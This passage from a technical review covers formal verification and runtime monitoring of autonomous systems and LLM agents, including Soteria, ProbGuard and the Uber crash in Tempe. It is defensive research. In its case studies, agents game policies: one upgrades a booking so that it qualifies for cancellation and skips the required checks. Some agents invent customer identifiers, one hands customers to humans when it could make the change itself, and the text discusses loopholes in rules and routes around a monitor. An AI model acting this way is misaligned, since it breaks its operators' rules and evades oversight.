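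A theorem combines the two parts. For two vehicles, let A₁ and A₂ be the agent programs, V₁ and V₂ the vehicles' physical behaviour and C the communication between them. V₁′, V₂′ and C′ are versions without time limits, while A₁′ and A₂′ keep only the agents' inputs and outputs. With ∥ for "running alongside" and ⊨ for "satisfies", the theorem is:

If V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ, V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ, and V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ, then the whole system satisfies both φₐ and φₜ.

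Here φₐ is a requirement on the agents' beliefs and choices, and φₜ is a requirement on timing. Dropping the time limits turns "the message arrives within 3 seconds" into "the message arrives eventually". A proof for this looser version still holds for the real system, as with the simplified braking model.

The theorem assumes that no requirement mixes time and belief, as "within five seconds the car believes it has stopped" does. It also assumes that the agents' own computing takes no time and that the hand-built automata behave like the code. To support the last assumption, Kamali and colleagues wrote formulas describing the automata's untimed behaviour and checked them on the agent program. They planned to generate the automata from the code, which would give a stronger guarantee.

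The verified program also left out two procedures, one for keeping the platoon safe when messages are delayed and one for dissolving it when the delay persists. When these were included, AJPF failed to verify any property. The proof therefore covers routine decisions but not some of those most likely to matter in an emergency.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a third analysis, of the road space a vehicle needs. Combining formal approaches is fairly common. Azaiez and colleagues found that 31 of the 181 papers they examined used more than one.

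### A robot that believes it has stopped

In November 2025 the same method appeared in a safeguard for nuclear inspection robots at FMAS, the annual workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, left a robot's ordinary navigation software unverified and put a small Gwendolen agent in charge of stopping it. The agent has one plan. When it perceives an obstacle within 5 centimetres, it sends a stop command and then adds the belief that the robot has stopped. AJPF verified

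□(B *too_close* ⇒ ◇ B *stopped*).

The agent adds the second belief itself, so the formula would hold even if the wheels kept turning. The formula also sets no deadline, although the robot has only 5 centimetres in which to stop. Even if it reacts instantly, a robot that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 0.7 m/s or less.

The check may have been weaker than it looks. In the published excerpt, the simulated environment supplies *stopped* at random but never supplies *too_close*. Unless another part of the program supplies it, the agent never perceives an obstacle during the check, and the formula holds for that reason alone.

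A second program passes the navigation software's commands to the wheels, or replaces them with zero velocity when the agent requests a stop. The team modelled the program's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that it does this correctly.

Physical tests supplied some of the missing evidence. In a laboratory, the team moved obstacles into the robot's path, and the robot stopped every time. But the agent and the navigation software share a laser scanner and a computer, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that stops near a hazard may not be safe there.

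### From goals to a hybrid automaton

Engineers can verify the consequences of an agent's choices, as well as the choices themselves, by putting the decisions and the physics into one model. Braman's doctoral thesis at Caltech, *Safety Verification and Failure Analysis of Goal-Based Hybrid Control Systems* (2009), does this for *goal networks*, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed as an alternative to fixed sequences of spacecraft commands. A goal is a constraint on a physical quantity over some period, such as keeping a rover below a certain speed until it reaches a rock. A goal can have several tactics, each with its own subgoals, so the rover can change tactics after a fault.

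Each set of goals in the network that the rover can pursue together becomes a mode of a hybrid automaton. The goals determine how the variables change in that mode, and the conditions for finishing a goal or changing tactics become guards. Every step in the network has a matching step in the automaton and vice versa, so an unsafe state is reachable in one exactly when it is reachable in the other. The model checker PHAVer can then search the automaton for unsafe states, such as having too little power to recover.

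This search required a lot of computation for large networks, so Braman wrote another tool, InVeriant, for networks whose transitions depend only on the system's state. It first finds modes whose invariants are compatible with the unsafe condition, then checks whether the system can reach them. She applied the methods to a complex rover and to a proposed flying robot for Saturn's moon Titan.

The physics in the model has to be simple, because the method only works with *linear* hybrid automata, in which the rates of change can't depend on the variables' current values. The braking car would therefore need the same kind of simplification as before.

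Braman also calculates the probability that a verified system fails because its estimate of its own state is wrong. Two accidents motivated this work. NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into the satellite it was meant to approach, because its estimated position was wrong and its collision avoidance didn't work. Caltech's driverless car swerved into concrete barriers in a 2005 competition after a laser sensor failed and its GPS signal degraded. In both cases, the control system did not account for the health of the sensors used to estimate position.

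### Decisions written in other languages

All these methods need a program that a checker can analyse, and few programmers use Gwendolen. *Behaviour trees* are far more common in robotics. The robot's software runs through the tree from the root at regular intervals, called ticks. The leaves test conditions or perform actions, and each returns success, failure or "running". A *sequence* node works through its branches until one fails, and a *selector* tries its branches until one succeeds. If either reaches a branch that is still running, it stops there until the next tick. A drone's selector might first try the sequence "battery low, land" and, if the battery is fine, continue the mission. The order of the branches sets their priority, so a mistake in the order, such as putting the mission first, can prevent the drone from responding to a low battery.

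*BehaVerify*, presented at the 2026 FMAS workshop, translates behaviour trees into state models. A simple translation needs a transition for every node the program visits, so two ticks, or passes through the tree, take 15 transitions for one small drone tree. BehaVerify computes the result of each tick as a single transition, which reduces the total to two.

The translation assumes that the surroundings change only between ticks. If a test and the action that follows it happen in the same tick, the translation can't reveal an error like the shuttle's, in which the condition becomes false between the two. Engineers have to make sure that a tick is short enough for the assumption to hold.

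Researchers have also analysed programs that imitate human thinking. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026), Langenfeld and colleagues translated models written in one such system, ACT-R, into timed automata. If a direct translation is impractical, software can try to learn an automaton from the program's behaviour. At the 2025 workshop, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle presented an automaton learned from a simulated human operator and refined until it was precise enough for designing the automation that shares control with the person. Agents whose decisions come from a language model have no written plans to translate, so engineers may have to learn a model of their behaviour too.

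## Can the same methods verify agents built on language models?

An *LLM agent* is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions step by step. The actions are usually calls to software tools, such as a booking system or a program that runs code. A model checker can't explore the agent's decisions the way AJPF explores a Gwendolen program, because the decisions come from billions of learned numbers instead of plans that a programmer wrote.

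Engineers therefore leave the language model out of the state model and treat its next call as nondeterministic, like the passengers' choices in the shuttle example. They can still model the tools, the record of earlier calls, and the agent's plan if they require it to write one. A proof about these parts establishes limits on which calls reach the tools, regardless of how the language model generates them.

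Some developers already write part of the state model themselves. In frameworks such as LangGraph, they define an agent's workflow as a graph with fixed steps, which software can check before the agent runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a tool called AgentProof that examined 18 such workflows. It found structural defects in 27% of them and violations of a rule about human approval in 55%. But most deployed agents choose their steps as they run, so there is no complete graph to check in advance.

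### Fixed rules for actions

The simplest safeguard is to check each action before the agent carries it out. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a check and a response. Suppose someone tells a household robot to fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. The "pour" action triggers a rule that checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The laptop isn't, so the rule stops the robot before it pours. Other rules can ask the user for confirmation, make the language model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action.

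In tests on household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of harmless tasks that the robot completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. In another test, an agent was told to write risky code. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs it tried to run (91%), excluding two categories in which its code lacked the intended flaw.

The team wrote these rules for the same kinds of risk it then tested, so the results show that such rules can describe known dangers, but not how many unforeseen ones they would catch. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples flagged 87% of the risky code and 71% of the household hazards.

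Some violations are hard to catch with a rule about a single action because each action is acceptable on its own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. The agent obtains the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and adds ammunition to the free-text part of the cargo manifest. The aircraft misuses the medical emblem when it crosses the line.

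To recognise this, a monitor needs the aircraft's position, a record of when it received the marking, and the text of the manifest. Kekatos and colleagues use a separate check for each and combine the verdicts. Their monitor tests each call on a copy of its world model and allows the real call only if the combined verdict permits it. In simulations, no attack succeeded against all three checks together, but a substantial share succeeded whenever the team left one out.

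### Predicting a violation

A rule that fires just before a violation may fire too late. Suppose a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the agent is carrying groceries in from the car when the ten minutes are nearly up, it may not get back in time. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, from the same research group as AgentSpec, try to predict such violations with a Markov chain learned from the agent's past behaviour:

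1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts, here whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The expert also marks the unsafe combination.
2. The software records the agent at work and counts its transitions. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of about 17%.
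3. It adds one to the count of every transition that is physically possible, so that a rare event doesn't get a probability of zero. If the agent left a state 20 times, had three possible next states and never went to the unsafe one, the estimated risk is 1/23, or about 4%.
4. While the agent runs, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

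For example, if the threshold is 0.9 and the probability of staying safe is 0.86, the agent receives a warning that lists the rule, the current state and the risky transition. The agent can then turn off the stove before it leaves.

The ProbGuard team tested this on household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
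| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevents most unsafe runs but also most useful ones. Warnings work better, allowing about as many completed tasks as stopping at a threshold of 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. But a warning is only text, so the agent may ignore it.

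The probabilities are rough because the team learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. For a household agent, the team would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the estimated probability of any property was within 0.1 of the true one. Even that guarantee assumes that the chosen facts include all the relevant history, such as whether the agent has already ignored a warning. The estimates can also become outdated when a supplier updates the language model.

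ProbGuard also gave early warnings in a driving simulator, although the driving software wasn't an LLM. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave warnings between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before the violation. Its earliest warning, 38.7 seconds ahead, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that setting it also raised a false alarm in every safe test.

AgentSpec's rules need no recorded runs, and a user can read why a rule blocked an action. ProbGuard can intervene earlier and doesn't need a rule for every dangerous action, but somebody still has to define the unsafe states. Neither method checks whether the agent has a safe way to finish its task.

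### Checking a plan before any call

If the agent has to write its plan in a formal language, software can check the whole plan before the agent makes its first tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and Eckhoff, 2026) does this to defend against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. It turns the plan into a finite transition system that also records where each piece of data came from. A model checker then checks this system against the security rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the agent receives the counterexample and can repair the plan.

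Soteria, a system from Princeton University and the data company Snowflake, uses a prover for a similar check and also monitors the agent while it carries out the plan. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) represents each plan as a *guarded transition system*, whose states are the stages of a procedure and whose transitions can call tools and have guards. Each tool has a *contract*, made up of a precondition that must be true before the call and a postcondition that the tool guarantees afterwards. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number.

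Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel reservation RES123. In the paper's simplified example, the airline has two rules. The agent must first verify that the customer hasn't already flown any of the flights, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. The language model proposes this plan, where h is the age of the booking in hours:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
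| Look up | Get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate h | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if h ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

The verifier works through the plan and keeps a formula Σ for each state, which describes everything known when the agent gets there. For a transition with guard g that calls a tool with postcondition Q, the formula becomes

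Σ(next) = Σ(current) ∧ g ∧ Q.

If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". At "Check rules", Σ contains what the first two tools guarantee about the reservation and its age. At "Cancel", Σ also contains h ≤ 24. Each state's formula covers every reservation that could reach it, so the verifier doesn't have to try them one by one.

It then uses the prover in Dafny, the language that also served for the nuclear inspection robot, to make three checks:

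- **Contracts.** Every call must satisfy the tool's precondition P, so the prover has to show that Σ ∧ g ⇒ P.
- **Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. Each state has to be possible, and where the plan branches, at least one guard must hold: Σ ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The plan above passes. If its guards were h < 24 and h > 24, a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go.
- **Policy.** Every path through the plan must obey the airline's rules. The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path, with their order, inputs and results, and also tracks which tool's output each value came from.

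The rule about flown flights becomes

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true.

The formula requires that before every cancellation c, a check c′ on the same reservation confirms that no flight has been flown. The plan's path to "Done" includes a cancellation but no such check, so the formula is false and the verifier rejects the plan before any tool has run, leaving the reservation intact.

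Soteria reports which rule the plan broke, and the language model can try again up to eight times. The formula requires the plan to make the missing call and the call's result to be true, so the plan also needs a new branch that leads to "Not permitted" if the customer has already taken one of the flights.

Large plans are harder to get right, so Soteria builds them from smaller ones that it has already verified, such as one for cancelling and one for refunds. The main plan treats each of these *sub-plans* as a tool with a contract. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed all the checks when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

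The verifier does not accept plans with loops. It also assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If a tool's result breaks its postcondition, Soteria stops the task because the proof no longer applies.

### Keeping the agent to the rules

The language model can deviate from a verified plan, so a runtime monitor adds each proposed call to the task's log and blocks the call if the extended log would break a rule. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 too early, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent can also see the plan's remaining steps as a flowchart.

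The agent may depart from the plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, it can look up another reservation if the customer asks about it. Soteria also has a stricter mode that allows only the planned calls.

Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. A monitor that examines one call at a time can't enforce this, because the agent could always still read the file later. The plan check can, because it covers every path to the end. Since each task ends, the finished log also shows whether the agent obeyed the rule. (A log can't do this for the liveness properties in the first section, which concern systems that run forever.)

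### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs such as managing files and editing documents. They compared it with an agent without safeguards and with three other safeguards, including AgentSpec. Agents using Soteria broke none of the formal rules with any model, while the other agents broke rules in at least 7% of the tasks in every test.

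With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models, the agents completed these shares of the tasks. The second figure counts only tasks that they completed without breaking a rule:

| Safeguard | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% / 52.0% | 53.5% / 46.5% | 30.2% / 11.6% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0% / 56.0% | 44.7% / 37.7% | 27.9% / 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88.0% / 88.0% | 90.4% / 90.4% | 18.6% / 18.6% |

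Much of the improvement on retail tasks came from Opus making required changes more often, which has little to do with preventing harm. Without a plan, it often collected all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, compared with 100% when it had Soteria's plan.

On Toolathlon, Soteria completed 8 of 43 tasks. The agent without safeguards completed 13, but only 5 of those without a violation. Many of the violations on this benchmark were lapses in good practice, such as writing a file without first looking at the folder. A user who cares only about the finished file might therefore prefer the agent without safeguards.

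Soteria's lead over AgentSpec is also less certain with a weaker model. The team repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three attempts at each plan instead of eight. On average, Soteria completed 50.8% of the tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. However, Soteria had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

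To see which parts matter, the team added them one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: success, violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44%, 13 | 32%, 27 |
| With verification | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| With sub-plans | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| With the runtime monitor | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Verifying the plans made little difference until the monitor enforced the rules, because the agents often didn't follow their plans. The team added the monitor last, so the test doesn't show how well it would work without a verified plan.

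Soteria also costs more in conversations, because it makes a new plan each time the customer replies. An airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents, compared with 32 cents without safeguards. On Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cut the cost from 97 to 43 cents.

### From a policy to a formula

"No violations" means that the agent broke none of the formulas. The team counted violations with the same formulas that the monitor uses to block calls, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the monitor works. It shows that the agent obeyed the airline's actual policy only to the extent that the formulas express that policy.

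A language model drafted the formulas from the policy documents, and the researchers checked them by hand, clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 98 formulas. The researchers corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the first check hadn't found every error.

One of their examples shows how a loophole could remain. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and an agent without safeguards upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation. It then cancelled both without checking whether any flights had been flown. The agent got full marks on the benchmark because the reservations ended up cancelled. He and colleagues consider the upgrade a breach of the policy, yet any earlier lookup that shows business class satisfies their two printed formulas about cancellation. An agent could therefore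 upgrade the reservation, look it up again, confirm that no flight had been flown and cancel it without violating either formula.

Language models can't yet do this translation reliably on their own. Dantas and colleagues report results from a benchmark called Planetarium, in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for such problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Software catches an invalid formula at once, but a valid formula with the wrong meaning can pass every check and make an unsafe plan look safe. The mistranslated Continental constraint, which left out the detected obstacle, was this kind of error.

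These percentages are weak evidence of how well current models would translate an airline's policy, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and translating a planning problem is a different task. The survey rates the certainty of the finding "Very Low", the lowest level on a scale adapted from GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate evidence. This rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Seven of the survey's nine main claims received it, usually because they rest on a single study in a narrow field, and none received the highest rating. When three of the survey's authors repeated its search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the first search should have included.

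### Does blocking keep agents from finishing?

An agent blocked from taking a forbidden step may find a permitted one, give up or try something worse. Dantas and colleagues highlight a study in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks in most settings. They call this gap the "verifier tax" and attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes when their first is blocked.

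The low figure comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), but the paper's data don't show that blocking caused it. *The Verifier Tax* tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on airline and retail tasks. Without a verifier, the agents already completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks safely, depending on the model and the type of task. With a verifier that knew the policy, they still completed only 0% to 4.7% safely, though no combination of model and task type did worse than before.

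The most common violation was making up an identifier. In one retail task, a customer didn't want to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. This run had no verifier, so the agent wasn't trying to get around a block.

The 94% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. With the verifier in place, the agent completed 21.5% of these tasks, and nearly all of the completed tasks still contained a violation. The verifier was the same language model with different instructions, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell whether an identifier is real. They propose a program that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call. Soteria's formulas can express such a rule because its log records where each value came from.

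Other studies suggest that blocking an action interferes less with the task when the agent gets help to continue. ProbGuard's agent completed far more tasks when the monitor warned it than when the monitor stopped it at the same threshold. In simulations by Kekatos and colleagues, four out of five runs in which the monitor blocked an action still reached an acceptable outcome. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which makes the language model generate a permitted call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

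Soteria's tests allow a more direct comparison, because the team ran the same models on the same tasks with and without a plan. With Opus on retail tasks, AgentSpec's rules reduced completion from 53.5% to 44.7%, while Soteria raised it to 90.4%. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, both raised it from 48% to 60%. Blocking therefore doesn't always reduce completion, and when it does, a plan can more than offset the loss. But Soteria's plans came with rules that people had checked by hand, for a small set of tools whose behaviour was known. An agent with access to the open web or a company's whole computer system would need contracts for many more tools, and each contract would have to match what its tool does.

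## How does one find out whether the model matches the system?

Proofs, shields and monitors all depend on a model, and a real system can differ from its model in several ways. The machine may not move as the equations predict, or its sensors may report a state it isn't in. The code may take steps that the model does not allow. The operator may expect the machine to be in a different mode from the one it is in. Engineers need a different check for each mismatch.

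### Brakes that are weaker than the model

The guard on the braking vehicle assumes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s². At 15 m/s, with a gap of 24.5 metres, the vehicle then stops with 2 metres to spare. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 28.1 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 · 4 · 24.5) ≈ 5.4 m/s. The proof is valid, but it covers only vehicles that brake at 5 m/s² or more.

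A safety proof carries over to a real system as long as the system reaches only states that the model can reach. Nobody can establish this in advance, because the system's exact behaviour is unknown. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore checks it while the system runs. At each sample, a monitor tests whether the model could have moved from the previous measured state to the current one.

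Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds m litres and contains x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The model allows any inflow up to (m − x)/ε, at which the tank would be just full by the next decision. For a step of t seconds that ends at level x⁺, the monitor checks

One can check whether the model matches the system by testing measured steps against the model's conditions. Suppose the model has a state x that changes at a constant rate f for a time t, and x⁺ is the state measured afterwards. The step fits the model if −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε. Here ε is the longest time a step may take, and the upper bound on f keeps x from exceeding its limit m during that time.

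Evaluating the monitor's formula takes only arithmetic, because the theorem prover KeYmaera X has already dealt with the differential equation. The prover automatically derives the formula from the verified model and proves it correct. An engineer deriving it by hand could easily make a mistake. For instance, because the model's program sets the timer t to zero, the engineer might write t = 0 into the monitor and forget that the timer then runs.

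A monitor for the safety requirement itself would react too late, so ModelPlex uses three others. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller decides every 2 seconds, so the largest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second:

| Monitor | What it checks | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the model allows the command | It rejects any inflow above 0.5 litres per second |
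| Model monitor | Whether the model could have produced the latest change | It reports a fault if the level has risen by 1.4 litres instead of 1 |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the next step could be unsafe if the physics deviates by a stated amount | If 0.2 litres per second more than commanded may flow in, it rejects any inflow above 0.3 |

When a monitor's check fails, a verified fallback takes over, as in the Simplex architecture. The fallback can replace a bad command that hasn't yet reached the valves or brakes, but it can't undo a physical effect that has already happened, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains.

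The vehicle with weak brakes is in the second situation. Half a second after it starts to brake, the model predicts a speed of 12.5 m/s, but the vehicle is travelling at 13 m/s. A model monitor detects the discrepancy immediately, but full braking is already the fallback, so the vehicle still crashes. To prevent this, the engineer has to decide beforehand how weak the brakes might be. If they may deliver as little as 4 m/s², the guard must require 35.6 metres instead of 30. Mitsch and Platzer's guarantee also needs a limit on the deviation. Without one, their monitors can still give a warning but can't guarantee safety.

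A model monitor is more useful when it detects a fault during ordinary driving. If a command to brake at 2 m/s² produces only 1.6 m/s², the vehicle still has time to slow down and keep a larger gap. A slippery road is harder to detect this way because it may not affect gentle braking at all. Engineers must also allow some tolerance in the equations, because measured levels and speeds never match predictions exactly. The monitor raises constant false alarms if the tolerance is too small and misses real faults if it is too large.

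ModelPlex formulas use exact real numbers, but computers round, so *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) warns that a computer can't run them directly without error. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues solve this problem by generating executable controllers and monitors from the verified model, with proofs that cover the translation. They tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. The approach still assumes that the physical surroundings behave as modelled, which the monitors check at run time.

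Components also age after a regulator has approved the system. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes giving the system two further models. A *self model* describes how each component should behave, and a *safety model* contains the assumptions under which the regulator certified the system. The system compares the two as it runs to check whether it is still within its certified limits.

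In their example, a sensor that should deliver 20 readings per second drops to 10, and the agent concludes that the sensor has malfunctioned. It can then alert the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors. For a vehicle at 15 m/s, the slower rate doubles the distance covered between readings from 0.75 to 1.5 metres, and one would have to check in the safety model whether the guard's margin covers the extra distance. A sensor that delivers wrong data at the right rate is harder to detect. The agent needs a description of what plausible data look like, and even with one it will miss errors that look plausible.

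### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

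| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
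| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of movement to show that the pedestrian was crossing. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

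For a pedestrian, the state has to include speed and direction, and the Uber software deleted both each time it relabelled her.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the car could avoid her only by braking harder than its design allowed. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

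When the second was over, the software still couldn't avoid the collision with the braking it was allowed. It was designed not to brake hard just to make an impact less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also examined the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the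 crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake as hard as permitted even when braking can't prevent a collision.

A proof about the planner alone could have missed all this. Until the last 1.2 seconds, the predicted paths did not require the planner to brake for her. As with the Cruise crash, the model would have needed one variable for the true situation and another for the software's estimate of it, with transitions that make the two differ.

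### Perception errors as probabilities

Engineers can take those transitions from test data. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this with a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often a neural network gives each answer for each true state.

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images with a pedestrian in the car's path and labels 50 of them "clear". The model then gives the estimate "clear" a probability of 0.05 when the true state is "pedestrian ahead". Combining such probabilities with the controller and the car's motion gives a Markov chain, from which a tool such as PRISM can compute the probability of a collision.

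If the car has three images in which to detect the pedestrian, its chance of missing her in all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But 50 misses in 1,000 images are compatible with a true miss rate of about 3.8% to 6.5%, so the chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 3,600. For this reason, researchers calculated confidence intervals in a study of aircraft that use a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway.

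The assumption that errors on the three images are independent is a more serious problem. If the network misses the same 5% of pedestrians every time, perhaps because they are pushing bicycles, the risk is 400 times as high, at 1 in 20. The confusion matrix is the same whether or not the errors are independent. In Tempe the software made related errors for more than four seconds, so a realistic model needs a separate state for persistent errors. The test images also have to resemble the conditions in which the car will drive.

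Engineers can put a limit on the error instead of using probabilities. A *perception contract* is a relation between the true state and the estimate, such as "the camera overestimates the gap by at most 5%". With this contract, the braking vehicle may drive on only if the estimated gap is at least 31.5 metres, and the braking proof then covers the camera as well. No one can prove that the network meets the contract, because that would require a mathematical description of how every scene looks to a camera, so engineers test the network on images whose true distances they know.

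Mitra and colleagues recently applied these contracts to aircraft that land by camera. They began with a wide range of lighting conditions and narrowed it until the contract both fitted the data and supported a safety proof. This produced ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the landing is safe, provided the network behaves there as it did on the data.

A vehicle can't check a perception contract while it drives, because it has access only to the estimate. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes a related point about monitors in general, whose validity depends on how the software turns physical conditions into events the monitor can observe. Some of the monitors in the 2025 survey therefore look only at the sequence of the network's outputs. In Tempe, such a monitor could have flagged the estimate as unreliable, whatever the object was, because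 the classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" within about a second.

### When a proof carries over to the code

Software can depart from its model even if the physics and the sensors are right. Any useful model leaves out detail, so let h be a function that converts each state of the program into a state of the model by dropping the detail. A proof about the model holds for the program if three conditions are met:

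- h takes every starting state of the program to a starting state of the model.
- Whenever the program can step from s to s′, the model can step from h(s) to h(s′), or the two are the same state.
- The facts that the requirement mentions are true in h(s) exactly when they are true in s.

Every run of the program then corresponds to a run of the model, so an invariant of the model also holds throughout every run of the program. For liveness properties, the engineer must also show that the program can't go on forever taking steps that don't appear in the model.

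Suppose an engineer leaves the battery out of the shuttle model. If the real shuttle does not depart when its battery is low, it has fewer runs than the model, so the safety proof still holds. But if a flat battery releases the door lock while the shuttle is moving, the real shuttle can take a step that the model lacks, and the proof no longer applies.

The conditions work in one direction only, so a counterexample in the model can still be a false alarm, as with the simplified braking model. Claims about what is possible don't carry over to the system either. "The vehicle can always reach a safe stop" may be true of the model only because it includes a manoeuvre the real vehicle can't perform.

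Engineers can avoid some of these differences by generating the code from the model. *From Timed Automata to Go* does this for timed automata and adds runtime monitoring, because the new code may have to work with older software that nobody has verified. If the code already exists, engineers usually have to test whether it matches the model.

### Comparing the program's logs with the model

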